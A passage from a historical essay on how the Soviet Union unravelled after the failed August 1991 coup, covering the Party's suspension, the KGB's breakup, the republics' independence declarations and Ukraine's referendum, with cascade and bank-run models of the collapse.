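At the same session Yeltsin announced that he had suspended the Russian Communist Party, the Party's branch in his republic, while investigators looked into its part in the coup. He added that the branch had never registered with Russia's justice ministry. Gorbachev accepted that some Party leaders had been cowards or accomplices, but he refused to treat "millions of workers and peasants as criminals". His refusal made little practical difference, because Yeltsin had already sealed the headquarters of the Central Committee, which ran the Party across the whole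 country.

Siegelbaum writes that Gorbachev reluctantly agreed to Yeltsin's dissolution of the Party. That compresses a process that took eleven weeks, and it skips Gorbachev's refusal:

| Date | Act |
|---|---|
| 22 August | Yeltsin forbids political activity in the armed forces in Russia |
| 23 August | Yeltsin suspends the Russian Communist Party, *Pravda* and five other Party newspapers |
| 24 August | Gorbachev resigns as general secretary, recommends that the Central Committee disband, and ends party activity in the army, the police and the KGB |
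| 29 August | The Soviet parliament suspends the Party throughout the country and freezes its money, but votes down a motion to ban it |
| 6 November | Yeltsin bans the Party in Russia, orders its organisations to disband and transfers its property to the state |

The vote on 29 August was 283 to 29, with 52 abstentions, according to RFE/RL's *Daily Report No. 165* (1991). The historian Roy Medvedev, a well-known dissident under earlier leaders, was one of the few deputies who defended the Party in the days that followed. He asked his colleagues to "let the Communists work in peace" and to stay within the constitution.

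In the November decree banning the Communist Party, reproduced in *Communist Party Banned* (1991), Yeltsin argued that it had never been a party but a mechanism for exercising power by fusing with the state. The decree was partisan, but historians largely agree with it on this point. Hahn thinks that the Soviet system intertwined party and state more closely than perhaps any other country's did, so bringing down the party undermined the state. Nothing in the Union's constitution replaced the Party in choosing officials. In Russia, Yeltsin took over that role. On 23 August, the day he suspended the Russian Communist Party, he also gave himself the authority to appoint and dismiss regional officials. RFE/RL's *Daily Report No. 161* (1991) listed dismissals in seven regions, in addition to four regional chiefs he had already removed.

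### The army and the KGB

The army fared better than the other central institutions. It kept a single command, and the winners trusted its new minister, Shaposhnikov. But he told television viewers on 25 August that he would replace 80% of the High Command, and he promised in *Izvestia* that the armed forces would never again act against their own people. When the Soviet parliament confirmed him four days later, he asked it for a law limiting the army to national defence.

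Gorbachev and Yeltsin both began to dismantle the KGB. On 24 August Yeltsin put its government telephone and cipher lines under Russian control, and in a separate edict he claimed its archives. Gorbachev announced on 26 August that KGB troops would go to the army, and two days later he appointed a commission under Sergei Stepashin, the head of the Russian parliament's security committee, to investigate the agency. Bakatin planned to transfer the officers who spied on the army and the police to those services. The two presidents' bodyguards also became a separate service.

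It was unclear whether Soviet or Russian authorities controlled the KGB's assets. On 29 August TASS reported that a new committee under Gorbachev would absorb the KGB's communications troops, although Yeltsin had claimed the same lines five days earlier. According to RFE/RL's *Daily Report No. 169* (1991), a KGB officer told The New York Times a week later that the Russian KGB now ran all government communications, had moved into parts of the Lubyanka, the KGB's Moscow headquarters, and had recruited its operational staff from the central KGB.

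The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Bakatin promised at his first press conference to disband the KGB's informant network and let people see their own files. What remained of the Soviet KGB later broke into three parts, and the National Security Archive (2016) counts this breakup among the lost ties between the republics. The Russian KGB grew as the Soviet one shrank. In late November, Yeltsin turned the Russian KGB into a Federal Security Agency that answered to him, according to Interfax (2021).

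### The cabinet, the presidency and the Congress

Gorbachev told the Russian deputies that his whole government should resign. The next day he put four men, led by Ivan Silayev, in charge of choosing a new one. Silayev was still Russia's prime minister, and his Russian government took control of the Union's economic ministries that same day until a new cabinet was formed. On 26 August eight Russian ministers and officials received Union posts, including the finance ministry and the state bank, according to RFE/RL's *Daily Report No. 162* (1991).

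That takeover lasted two days. On 28 August Arkady Volsky, another of the four, announced that Silayev's appointments were cancelled and that the old ministers' deputies would run the ministries. The head of the state bank got his job back, and the Russian sent to run the finance ministry had reportedly never turned up. But the same day the Soviet parliament passed a vote of no confidence in the old cabinet for failing to oppose the Committee, and Silayev's group of four governed in its place.

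On 29 August the deputies debated a motion to revoke the special powers that the Congress had given Gorbachev as president in 1990. It failed at the first vote, after several speakers argued that he had rarely used the powers. Others replied that the Emergency Committee had used them, and this changed enough minds for the motion to pass by 279 votes to 37.

The Congress of People's Deputies, which stood above the parliament and elected its members, met from 2 to 5 September. Gorbachev and the leaders of ten republics presented a plan for a transitional government, and the deputies approved it by 1,682 votes to 43. Republics could now suspend Soviet laws that conflicted with their constitutions, and a new chamber of republic delegates could veto laws. The vice-presidency was abolished. A State Council of Gorbachev and the republics' leaders would direct the transition.

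The deputies refused to end the Congress's regular sessions but approved every other clause. RFE/RL reported the vote under the heading "Congress saves itself", though historians often write that the Congress disbanded itself, as does the National Security Archive. The deputies had, however, given up the powers that made those sessions worth holding, and the Congress did not meet again before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

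In a survey of 994 of the deputies published during the session, 66% named Yeltsin as the country's true leader and 41.3% named Gorbachev (they could name more than one person). Anatoly Sobchak, the mayor of Leningrad, also ranked above Gorbachev. RFE/RL's *Daily Report No. 168* (1991) also noted that a psychologist had opened a consulting room in the foyer, partly for deputies who felt inadequate because of how they had behaved during the coup.

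### Exposed weakness

The centre had used force badly before August, but after Vilnius a cautious official could tell himself that Gorbachev had held the army back and that a harder man would not. In the coup, the heads of the army, the KGB and the police acted together, with no president to restrain them, and still gave up within three days. If they couldn't make people obey, a weakened Gorbachev wasn't going to. This was common knowledge, because the whole country had followed the failure on television.

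Suppose an official gains 1 point if he ignores an order from Moscow and goes unpunished, loses 4 if Moscow punishes him, and gets 0 if he obeys. If *q* is the chance of punishment, ignoring the order is worth (1 − *q*) − 4*q*, or 1 − 5*q*, so he obeys only while *q* is above 20%. If an event cuts his estimate of *q* from 25% to 10%, he stops obeying, and so does everyone in his position who saw the same thing. Moscow then has more people to punish and fewer people willing to punish them, so the actual chance of punishment also falls.

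The army had obeyed most of its orders during the coup, and the order to storm the White House probably never came. But the people best placed to correct the widespread belief that the army had refused to act had reasons not to. Gorbachev told the Russian parliament that the special forces had refused to act and that the troops had taken "a principled position". The commander of the Far Eastern district, Viktor Novozhilov, told *Le Monde* that Yazov had ordered him to shut down news organisations and deploy troops, and that he had ignored him. A month earlier such a statement would have ended a general's career. Shaposhnikov's promise then meant that the army really could not be relied on for a future crackdown, because the minister who would have to order one had publicly ruled it out.

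Armed units also acted as though the central government had lost its authority. On 24 August a Soviet deputy interior minister flew to Vilnius and took an uncompromising line about the OMON, the riot police who had terrorised Lithuania since January. The next day the OMON abandoned their barracks, and Yeltsin, the Russian president, told the Lithuanians that the unit was being disbanded. Its commander asked European governments to grant asylum to 80 of his men. He said his one regret was "that the USSR no longer exists", although it would not be dissolved for another four months.

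The KGB was just as passive at home. Time reported that when a crowd attacked the statue of the agency's founder outside the Lubyanka, the KGB only issued a statement disowning the "group of adventurists" its own chairman had led.

### Compromised institutions

The American scholar John Dunlop argues in *The August 1991 Coup and Its Impact on Soviet Politics* (2003) that when later events pushed the Soviet Union towards collapse, nobody was left who could stop it. The bodies that might ordinarily have tried to hold the country together had all taken part in the coup. These were the Party apparatus, the secret police, the military-industrial complex, the defence ministry and the state administration.

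Arresting the plotters did not solve this problem, because their subordinates also came under suspicion. The KGB's counter-intelligence chief was detained on suspicion of involvement. The prosecutor general had been abroad during the coup, but he resigned because his first deputy had cooperated with the Committee. Deputies accused the parliament's chairman, Anatoly Lukyanov, of helping to organise the plot and stripped him of his immunity. The Party's secretariat spent the last week of August insisting that it had known nothing in advance. Officials who had to account for their actions on 19 August could not credibly argue for keeping the Union together, and any argument for a strong centre now sounded like the Committee's.

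At first officials were held responsible for supporting the Committee, but soon failing to oppose it was enough. Parliament dismissed the cabinet on those grounds and dissolved its own defence and security committee for passivity. Since most officials had waited to see who would win, almost any central body could be accused of the same failure.

Dunlop's argument works well for the Party, the KGB and the cabinet. It's less convincing for the army, which had a popular new minister and a working chain of command but was no longer willing to act inside the country after being sent to Moscow and called back. The Komsomol, the Party's youth league, is harder still to explain this way. Its leaders condemned the coup the day after it began, so they had nothing to apologise for, but on 4 September they in effect disbanded the league anyway. Reformers in the league had been saying for years that it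 had outlived its purpose. Some of these institutions were already so weak by August that they could not have survived even if they had played no part in the coup.

### Credit to the rescuer

The people who had visibly resisted the coup gained the power to decide who was guilty. Siegelbaum compares 1991 with General Kornilov's failed coup of 1917: in both years, whoever could most persuasively claim to have defeated the coup benefited from its failure, and the surviving government did not.

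Yeltsin was already claiming authority over the army on 21 August, when he told President Bush by telephone that troops and tanks were leaving Moscow "based on my order", according to a record from the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991). In fact, the army's commanders had decided on the withdrawal that morning. In a second call, he reported that his vice-president and Silayev had brought Gorbachev safely home (*Telcon with Boris Yeltsin, President of the Russian Republic, USSR*, 1991). At noon on 22 August a huge crowd cheered Yeltsin outside Moscow's White House, where the Russian tricolour had replaced the Soviet flag, and the city's mayor declared him a Hero of the Soviet Union.

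Gorbachev had appointed the men who imprisoned him, and Sobchak and others reminded him of it. His imprisonment might otherwise have won him sympathy. On 26 August he admitted to the Soviet parliament that he had ignored warnings and been too tolerant of the hardliners.

The credit for defeating the coup gave Yeltsin the power to appoint officials. He announced at a meeting in KGB headquarters that Barannikov would become a Soviet minister. He could also decide who else received credit for resisting the coup. On 23 August he introduced Grachev, the new first deputy defence minister, as the man who had organised the defence of the White House, although Grachev had been helping to plan an attack on it three days earlier. The new foreign minister, Boris Pankin, seems to have got the job because he spoke out against the coup from his embassy in Prague, though RFE/RL could find no sign that he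 did so before late on 20 August.

Yeltsin closed *Pravda* and the other Party papers without a court order, relying on his decree that put institutions on Russian soil under Russian jurisdiction. Sobchak and Alexander Yakovlev, who had designed many of Gorbachev's reforms, criticised the closures. They could do so because they had opposed the coup, whereas a Party secretary's defence of *Pravda* would have been dismissed. Most of the papers re-registered as independent and were back within two weeks.

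### A second coup?

On 5 September Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, wrote to the president in *Developments in the USSR* (Scowcroft 1991) that Yeltsin had moved "too quickly and openly to put Russians in control of the Union". Between 22 and 24 August, he said, Yeltsin had dictated a provisional Union government made up only of Russians, in "what looked almost like a second coup". The National Security Archive's summary of the memo keeps "second coup" but drops "almost", which makes Scowcroft sound more certain than he was.

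He thought that Yeltsin's conduct, together with a warning about borders to republics that might leave the Union, had frightened the other leaders and given Gorbachev a chance to win their support. That may be why the Russian ministers had to hand back their Union posts so quickly. Yeltsin gained authority in Moscow because he was credited with defeating the coup, but in Kazakhstan or Ukraine this made him look like a new central power.

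Yeltsin's defenders have a good case for the first three days. He had won an election, the men running the Union's armed services were committing a crime, and somebody had to tell soldiers whom to obey. Decree No. 61 applied only until the emergency session of the Congress. The danger also continued after the tanks began to leave. Yeltsin told Bush on 21 August that KGB special forces were still ignoring his orders and could attack. That day a speaker in the Russian parliament warned that the forces behind the coup were still active, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. On 24 August Yakovlev was saying that cleverer people might try again, but by 3 September he no longer believed it.

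The decree on property doesn't fit this defence, even though Yeltsin signed it during the siege. He told Gorbachev in front of the deputies that before the coup he had been threatening to issue such a decree. Claiming the factories and oilfields by emergency decree, instead of negotiating for them, did not protect anyone from the KGB. Neither did taking over the economic ministries, which the Russian government did on 24 August, when the plotters were in prison and loyal men headed the army, the KGB and the police.

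Scowcroft's phrase is unfair to Yeltsin's conduct on 19 August but nearly accurate for 24 August. The "almost" is still needed because Yeltsin used no troops, Gorbachev consented to most of what he did, and nobody tried to enforce the boldest step after Volsky cancelled it. In *Fireworks in Daylight*, a review of Robert Service's history in The Lamp, a journalist who lived in Moscow at the time judges Yeltsin far more harshly, and recalls that in 1993 Yeltsin had the army shell the same White House when his own parliament defied him. The shelling reveals a good deal about Yeltsin, but it can't show what he intended two years earlier.

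The time limit in Yeltsin's own decree is better evidence. The decree gave Russia command of Union bodies only until the Congress met, which it did on 2 September, but Yeltsin did not give them back. When Silayev, now responsible for the Union's economy, asked him to return some of the centre's powers, Yeltsin refused. By the end of the month Silayev had lost his post as Russia's prime minister.

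## 24 August to 26 December 1991: how the republics left

The three Baltic republics, which had been trying to leave the Soviet Union since before the coup, were the first to go. Lithuania had declared independence in March 1990. Estonia followed on 20 August 1991 and Latvia a day later, while the Emergency Committee still had tanks in Moscow. Yeltsin recognised both on 24 August, the European Community on 27 August and the United States on 2 September. The new Soviet State Council recognised all three republics on 6 September.

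Until then Gorbachev had insisted that a republic could leave only under a law of April 1990, which required a two-thirds majority in a referendum and a transition of up to five years. The Council let the Baltic states leave without applying that law, so any other republic's leader could conclude that it no longer bound him.

### The declarations

Georgia had declared independence in April. Ten more republics did so after the coup, six of them within eight days.

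| Date in 1991 | Republic declaring independence |
|---|---|
| 24 August | Ukraine |
| 25 August | Byelorussia (renamed Belarus in September) |
| 27 August | Moldova |
| 30 August | Azerbaijan |
| 31 August | Kirghizia (Kyrgyzstan), Uzbekistan |
| 9 September | Tajikistan |
| 23 September | Armenia |
| 27 October | Turkmenistan |
| 16 December | Kazakhstan |

Russia never declared independence, and the republics that did were not necessarily leaving. Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan declared independence, then agreed in November to join a new union. Most of these declarations look like insurance against the centre collapsing or turning hostile. In either case a republic could claim the troops and factories on its soil, and if the centre recovered, the republic's leader could go on negotiating.

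Ukraine's declaration was more serious because it came with a date, 1 December, for citizens to vote on whether to support it. From 24 August, only Ukrainian laws were to be valid in the republic. *The December 1, 1991 Referendum/Presidential Election in Ukraine* (1992), a report by staff of the American government's Helsinki Commission who observed the vote, puts the democratic opposition at about a third of the parliament. The declaration therefore needed the votes of communists, most of whom had favoured some kind of union a week earlier.

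### Why loyal communists left

The declaration opens by referring to the "mortal danger" that the coup had created for Ukraine. The fear was reasonable after Varennikov's visit to Kyiv, since the troops in Ukraine took their orders from Moscow. Parliament soon passed laws to create a Ukrainian army, a national guard and state frontiers, and to replace the republic's KGB with a Ukrainian security service. If anyone seized the defence ministry in Moscow again, they would have no lawful command over forces in Ukraine.

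According to the National Security Archive, republic leaders had "tasted sovereignty" and also worried about an assertive Russia, whether under Yeltsin or, later, under hardliners. On 26 August Yeltsin's press secretary announced that Russia reserved the right to raise the question of borders with neighbours that left the Union. Scowcroft took this as a warning to Ukraine and Kazakhstan that they would have to leave their Russianised regions behind. Ukraine had already declared independence two days earlier, but the announcement gave Ukrainians a reason not to go back on it. Russia sent a delegation to Kyiv, and before the end of August the two governments agreed to respect each other's territory.

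Many of these leaders also wanted to keep their jobs. They had risen through the Party, which was now disappearing, and Yeltsin was already dismissing regional officials in Russia. In Byelorussia the chairman of parliament, Mikalai Dzemyantsei, had sided with the Committee and lost his post on the day the republic declared independence. Communists could hope to avoid this by adopting the nationalists' main demand. The National Security Archive argues that republic leaders had to take over the nationalist cause to stop the nationalists from forming governments. Four republics' Party first secretaries went directly on to lead independent states, in Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, and some others returned to power later, but the Archive goes too far in saying that almost all of them eventually became leaders of independent states.

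Leonid Kravchuk is the clearest example, although he had never been first secretary. He had been the Ukrainian Party's second secretary, in charge of ideology, before becoming chairman of parliament. On the first day of the coup he stalled Varennikov, then asked people on television to stay calm and keep working, but did not condemn the Committee. When parliament met on 24 August, the opposition wanted to know why. Parliament declared independence that day with Kravchuk still its chairman, and by the end of the month its presidium had banned the Ukrainian Communist Party.

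Kravchuk then refused to discuss any new political union before the referendum. He travelled to the United States, Canada and France as the leader of a future independent state, and ran for president on the same day as the referendum. His main opponents, Vyacheslav Chornovil and Levko Lukianenko, had spent years in Soviet prisons for demanding what he now supported. Asked how his platform differed from Kravchuk's, Chornovil said there was almost no difference, except that "my program is 30 years old and Kravchuk's is three months old."

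By the autumn, Kravchuk could probably no longer have stopped Ukraine from leaving the Union. If he had refused to lead the process, he would have lost office to someone willing to do so. All seven registered presidential candidates supported independence, and the Helsinki Commission notes that parliament had been moving towards self-determination well before August.

### Chechnya

The loss of authority also spread inside Russia. Chechnya was part of an autonomous republic within Russia, which ranked below the fifteen Soviet republics. The autonomous republic's leader, Doku Zavgaev, had not condemned the coup, and on 6 September armed supporters of Dzhokhar Dudayev, a Chechen and former Soviet air force general, stormed the parliament in Grozny. Zavgaev resigned within days. Dudayev won a presidential election in late October and declared Chechnya independent on 1 November.

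Yeltsin responded, as Gorbachev might have, by decreeing a state of emergency and flying interior ministry troops to an airfield near Grozny. People in Grozny feared his decrees no more than Gorbachev's, and armed crowds blocked the troops at the airfield. Gorbachev would not commit Soviet forces, Russia's parliament refused to approve the decree, and the troops went home by bus.

### The looser treaty

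Gorbachev spent the autumn trying to rebuild the Union through the State Council, which his spokesman, Andrei Grachev, called an "awkward imitation of the U.N. Security Council". On 18 October eight republics signed an agreement on an economic community with a single currency. Yeltsin supported it, and Ukraine reluctantly initialled it on 6 November. The National Security Archive calls the agreement vague but thinks that Gorbachev's project briefly seemed to be on the right track in mid-October.

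On 28 October, as Gorbachev was leaving for a Middle East peace conference in Madrid, Yeltsin asked the Russian parliament for emergency powers to reform the economy. He wanted to free prices quickly and cut funding for most central bodies, including 90% of the Soviet foreign ministry's budget. He had not discussed the programme with the other republics, even though they shared the rouble. If Russia freed its prices and Ukraine kept its own low, traders would buy goods in Ukraine and sell them in Russia. The other republics would have to copy Russia, close their borders to trade or print their own money.

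In his memoirs Gorbachev traced this decision to September, when Gennady Burbulis, an adviser to Yeltsin, brought Yeltsin a secret memorandum in Sochi. Burbulis proposed that Russia become the Soviet Union's only legal heir and reform without the other republics. The National Security Archive interprets this as a strategy "to get rid of Gorbachev by dismantling the Union".

That may be true of Burbulis, whom Gorbachev called an "evil genius", but it is less certain of Yeltsin. He had a more ordinary reason to act alone, since the economy was failing and he had a mandate only in Russia. He also kept negotiating the treaty for another month. In October he may have decided only that Russia would not delay its reforms until there was a union, without deciding whether he wanted one.

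In Madrid Gorbachev told Bush that he wanted a single country with one army, an elected president and a shared power grid and transport network. Bush assured him of American support, but according to his briefing papers the prospects for a political union "seem nil". On 14 November Gorbachev and seven republics agreed to form a confederation called the Union of Sovereign States. He expected their leaders to initial the text on 25 November, but Yeltsin and the new Belarusian leader, Stanislav Shushkevich, insisted on sending it to their parliaments first. Ukraine would vote six days later, and nobody wanted to commit himself before knowing the result.

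### Ukraine's referendum

On 1 December, 90.32% of those who voted in Ukraine endorsed independence, on a turnout of 84.18%. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Ukrainian Independence Referendum* reproduces these official figures from Ukraine's state archives. The National Security Archive gives 70%, which is wrong even as a share of everyone entitled to vote, because multiplying turnout by the yes vote gives 76%. The same calculation for each region shows how much the regions differed.

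| Region | Turnout, % | Yes, % of votes | Yes, % of all eligible voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lviv | 95.24 | 97.46 | 93 |
| Kyiv (city) | 80.35 | 92.88 | 75 |
| Kharkiv | 75.68 | 86.33 | 65 |
| Donetsk | 76.73 | 83.90 | 64 |
| Crimea | 67.50 | 54.19 | 37 |
| Sevastopol | 63.74 | 57.07 | 36 |
| All Ukraine | 84.18 | 90.32 | 76 |

A majority of those who voted in every region chose yes, including in the industrial east with its large Russian population. In Crimea and Sevastopol, though, the yes voters were little more than a third of the electorate.

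In March 1991, 71% of Ukraine's voters had said yes to a renewed Soviet Union. If roughly the same people voted both times, at least six in ten of them supported the Union in March and independence in December. The ambiguous wording of the March question partly explains this, but opinion also moved a good deal during the autumn. Support for independence in polls rose from 63% in September to 77% in early October.

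Ukrainian voters heard little from opponents of independence. The republic's television and radio campaigned for a yes vote, and the nationalist movement Rukh sent between 10,000 and 20,000 activists, most of them from western Ukraine, into the east and south. Gorbachev and the central media warned that independence would be dangerous, but many Ukrainians told the Helsinki Commission's staff that this had only made them more determined. Soldiers stationed in the republic could vote whatever their nationality. Chornovil explained that Ukraine's leaders had taken care never to call the Soviet army an army of occupation.

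Kravchuk won the presidency in the first round with about 60%. He had toured the country in his own aeroplane while his rivals relied on Aeroflot, and he and the agriculture minister received 63% of the media coverage of the seven candidates. The opposition had also split its vote between several candidates. Poland and Canada recognised Ukraine on 2 December, and Lithuania and Latvia followed two days later, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine marks 33rd anniversary of independence referendum*.

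### The Belarus agreement and the end

The Helsinki Commission calls the referendum the "direct impetus" for what Yeltsin, Kravchuk and Shushkevich did a week later at a hunting lodge in the Belovezha forest in Belarus. Kravchuk made clear that Ukraine would not join a new union in any form, and Burbulis proposed that the three leaders dissolve the old one. Their aides drafted the text overnight, and on 8 December the leaders signed a declaration that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that a Commonwealth of Independent States would replace it. They claimed the right to do this because their republics had founded the Union in 1922, and the fourth founder, a federation in the Caucasus, had broken up in the 1930s.

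According to the National Security Archive, the three had not planned the agreement in advance and worried about how the centre would react. Less than ten minutes after signing, Yeltsin telephoned Bush and told him twice that Gorbachev didn't know. He also gave the impression that Nazarbayev, the Kazakh president, supported them and was on his way, but Nazarbayev was in Moscow and had no intention of joining them. Bush wrote in his diary that he was worried about military action.

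Gorbachev and Yeltsin each addressed the senior commanders that week, and the commanders did not move against the Commonwealth agreement. Russia's parliament ratified it on 12 December by 188 votes to 6. On 21 December eight more republics joined the Commonwealth at a meeting in Alma-Ata, the Kazakh capital, which left only Georgia and the Baltic states outside. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December. The next day the upper chamber of the Soviet parliament voted that the state had ceased to exist.

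### The exits as a cascade

Six declarations in eight days suggest that the republics were reacting to one another. In a cascade, each decision makes the next more attractive, so a small change can lead everyone to act. The economist Timur Kuran set out an influential theory of how this happens in revolutions in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He published it months before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and later used the theory to explain why almost nobody had expected them to.

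Kuran starts from the difference between what people want and what they are willing to say in public. Let *x* be a person's private wish for change, from 0 for none to 1 for complete change, and let *S* be the share of society that he expects to side with the opposition. He compares two sums:

- publicly supporting the government is worth *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)
- publicly supporting the opposition is worth *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*)

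The functions *f* and *F* measure what he gains from others on each side, and each grows with the number of people on its side. *N* measures the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as his public position gets closer to his private one. As *S* rises, the opposition becomes more rewarding and the government less so, until he switches. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, had called this switching point a threshold, meaning the number or proportion of others who must act before a given person does.

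In the 1991 case, the actors are republics, and each one's threshold is the number of others that must leave before it will. Suppose republic A will leave once one other has left, B once two others have, and so on up to E, which is waiting for five. No republic leaves at first because none has left yet. Then a shock lowers every threshold by one.

| Republic | Threshold before the shock | Threshold after | Others gone when it decides |
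|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Republic A now leaves without waiting for any other. B follows because one republic has left, C follows because two have, and the exits continue until all five have gone. E, the most loyal, still requires four others to leave first, so it goes after A, B, C and D.

The shock has to lower every threshold. If it had lowered only A's, A would have left alone, much as Lithuania tried to do in 1990. If it had lowered every threshold except C's, the run would have stopped after B, because C would still need three departures and see only two. An outsider who can't observe the thresholds can't tell these cases apart beforehand. As Tom Slee (2012) writes in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, "One spark sputters; an identical spark starts a prairie fire."

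The failed coup, which everyone had seen, was plausibly a shock to every republic at once. It reduced the risk of punishment for leaving and increased the risk of staying under a government that might fall into worse hands. In *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, Lustick and Miodownik (2019) tested Kuran's theory with simulated citizens and found that the spread of a cascade depended heavily on how much the citizens knew about one another's behaviour. How much the early followers could see mattered considerably more than the first movers' influence. The fifteen leaders could see one another very well, since parliaments vote in public and the leaders sat together on the State Council.

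The republics could also act on what they expected others to do. In the classroom version of Kuran's model in the University of Rochester's *COU 4*, people decide based on how many others they think will take part, before anyone has moved. That fits the autumn of 1991 better than a model in which each republic waits for others to leave first. Polls indicated weeks before Ukraine's vote that it was likely to leave, so Yeltsin and Shushkevich could take this into account when they declined to initial the treaty.

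Kuran's central idea, that people hide their real wishes, fits Ukraine's voters poorly. He defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. Ukraine held two secret ballots in 1991, with very different results, so many voters must have changed their minds or read the two questions differently. His account is more convincing for officials whose careers had required them to profess loyalty. Still, it is hard to know whether officials such as Kravchuk were revealing an old conviction or acquiring a new one.

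### Officials as depositors

In *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China*, the political scientist Steven Solnick (1996) studied the officials below the republics' leaders, who ran ministries, factories and Party branches. He compared them with depositors in a bank run. A bank lends out most of the money it takes in, so it can't repay everyone at once. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, the standard model, shows that the same bank can therefore survive if depositors are confident enough to leave their money in, or face a run if they panic and each tries to withdraw before the others.

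In his later book, *Stealing the State*, Solnick described a "colossal bank run" in which the deposits were the buildings, money and enterprises that officials managed for the state. Reforms that gave local officials more autonomy let them take these assets for themselves. An official who saw colleagues doing so learned that the organisation might not last, and that he might be left with nothing if he stayed loyal.

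One of Solnick's cases is the Komsomol youth league. In 1987 it began letting its local branches control their own money, at first in 56 large branches and then everywhere. By 1989 the budgets at each level were almost completely separate. Some of its ventures grew into very large businesses, including the bank Menatep. In March 1991 the league's leader told Solnick that republic branches that seceded could claim no share of the central leadership's investments, but the Lithuanian and Estonian organisations had already broken away or closed. Much less of the league remained by the time it disbanded that September.

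China gave its local officials more autonomy than the Soviet Union did and had no such run. Solnick argues that this was because Beijing could still monitor them and kept its reputation for punishing those who disobeyed. It still rotated or retired provincial leaders, including the Party secretary of Jiangsu, the richest province. Moscow had lost that reputation. Solnick noted that Russia's new leaders had not rebuilt it by the mid-1990s, when their war in Chechnya may have made matters worse by showing how much it took to punish a region.

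The comparison with a bank run has limits. *Bank Failures* (2026), a study of American banks, found that runs did not bring down observably stronger banks. Creditors of failed banks historically recovered only about 75% of what they were owed, including where there had been a run, which suggests that most of these banks were already insolvent. If the same holds for states, a run could bring down the Soviet centre only because it was already weak. This largely fits Solnick's account, in which the run started years before August 1991. Russia's government was also unlike a depositor, because it was taking over the bank. By December it had claimed the Soviet Union's ministries, property and place in the world.

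### Ukraine's weight

Kuran's model gives some people more influence than others, but he assumes that even the most influential ordinary person has very little, so each can treat the outcome as fixed and think only about his own position. That assumption is reasonable for a crowd of a million people but not for fifteen republics. Ukraine had 52 million people, a large share of Soviet industry and farmland, and nuclear weapons on its territory. Kravchuk could not treat the Union's future as a matter for others to decide, because his refusal to negotiate did much to decide it.

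Suppose we change the example so that four small republics will each leave only after three departures. If one of them leaves anyway, the other three stay, because there has been only one departure. But if Ukraine leaves and the four count its exit as three, they all leave at once. Their condition for leaving is the same in both cases, and Ukraine's exit meets it without a chain of earlier exits.

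Ukraine's exit mattered even more than this suggests, because it also changed what kind of union remained. The seven republics that agreed to the November treaty were Russia, Belarus and five Central Asian states. Yeltsin had little interest in a union without Ukraine, the second-largest Slavic republic, because Russia would have to support much poorer republics that could outvote it. Ukraine's exit left Russia with much weaker reasons to stay, and the union could not continue without Russia.

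The Central Asian leaders don't seem to have been joining a cascade of departures. Nazarbayev stayed away from the Belovezha hunting lodge and asked for a meeting in Alma-Ata to work out a successor federation. Kazakhstan declared independence on 16 December, four days after Russia's parliament ratified the agreement ending the Union.

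## 1991 to 2026: did the failed coup cause the collapse?

The Soviet Union ended four months after the coup, and Ukraine's declaration of independence named the coup as a reason for leaving. But the centre had been losing authority for about two years by then, and the country might have broken up anyway. Arguments about this often run together three claims:

- The coup caused the collapse if, without it, a union of most of the republics would have lasted for years.
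- The coup hastened the collapse if the union would have broken up anyway, only later.
- The coup shaped the collapse if it changed how the break-up happened, for example who inherited the KGB or how many people died.

The answer also depends on what counts as a collapse. The six republics that refused to negotiate the New Union Treaty had about 7% of the Soviet population in the 1989 census, and Ukraine had another 18%. A union without the six would still have included most of the old country, but Yeltsin had little interest in a union without Ukraine. So one can consistently believe both that the Baltic republics were certain to leave and that the coup destroyed the Union.

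### Was the Union already lost by August?

Dunlop gives the coup the largest role. In *The August 1991 Coup and Its Impact on Soviet Politics*, which updates a chapter from his 1993 book, he calls the December dissolution "the direct result of changes set in motion by the failed coup". He argues that the coup compromised the institutions that might have held the country together. The timing supports his argument. In mid-August eight republics still planned to sign the treaty, and within two weeks Ukraine had declared independence and the Party had stopped functioning.

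This does more to explain why nobody stopped the break-up than what drove it. Lithuania and Georgia had declared independence months before the coup, when the KGB and the Party were still in place.

The political scientist Mark Beissinger attributes that earlier pressure to nationalist protest. In *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002), he explained how a break-up that seemed impossible in 1987 could seem inevitable by 1991, and he restated the explanation in *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?* (2023). Glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, let people protest, and nationalist movements drew on one another's example. By the summer of 1989 there were several revolts at once, and the leadership could no longer put them down with the moderate force it was used to. The 1990 elections then brought the protesters' demands into the republics' parliaments.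 By early 1991, Beissinger concludes, the Soviet Union "could not have been pieced back together", and the only open questions were when and how far it would fall apart.

Beissinger's best evidence is the vote on Russia's declaration of sovereignty in June 1990, which passed by 907 to 13. Three years earlier nobody could have imagined Russia claiming sovereignty against the Soviet state, but now politicians of every kind supported it. Six republics were openly leaving, and Beissinger thinks Azerbaijan would have joined them if Soviet troops had not occupied it in a bloody crackdown in January 1990. From November 1990 Ukraine increasingly claimed the attributes of a state, including its own currency and army. By the start of 1991, he says, most of the elite and a quarter of the population believed the Soviet system could not be saved.

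All of this makes it hard to believe that all fifteen republics could have stayed together, but it is weaker evidence that no smaller union was possible. Many of the 907 deputies wanted more power for Russia inside the Union, and a year later Russia's leaders were still negotiating a treaty to stay in it. Even if a quarter of the population had given up on the system, that left a majority who had not. The elite's pessimism matters more, because officials who expect a state to fail stop taking risks for it. For the same reason, a change in their expectations might have slowed the decline.

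### The money for grain

Yegor Gaidar, the economist who ran Russia's market reforms and was for a time its acting prime minister, argued in *The Soviet Collapse* (2007) that the state's decisive problem was that it could no longer pay for food.

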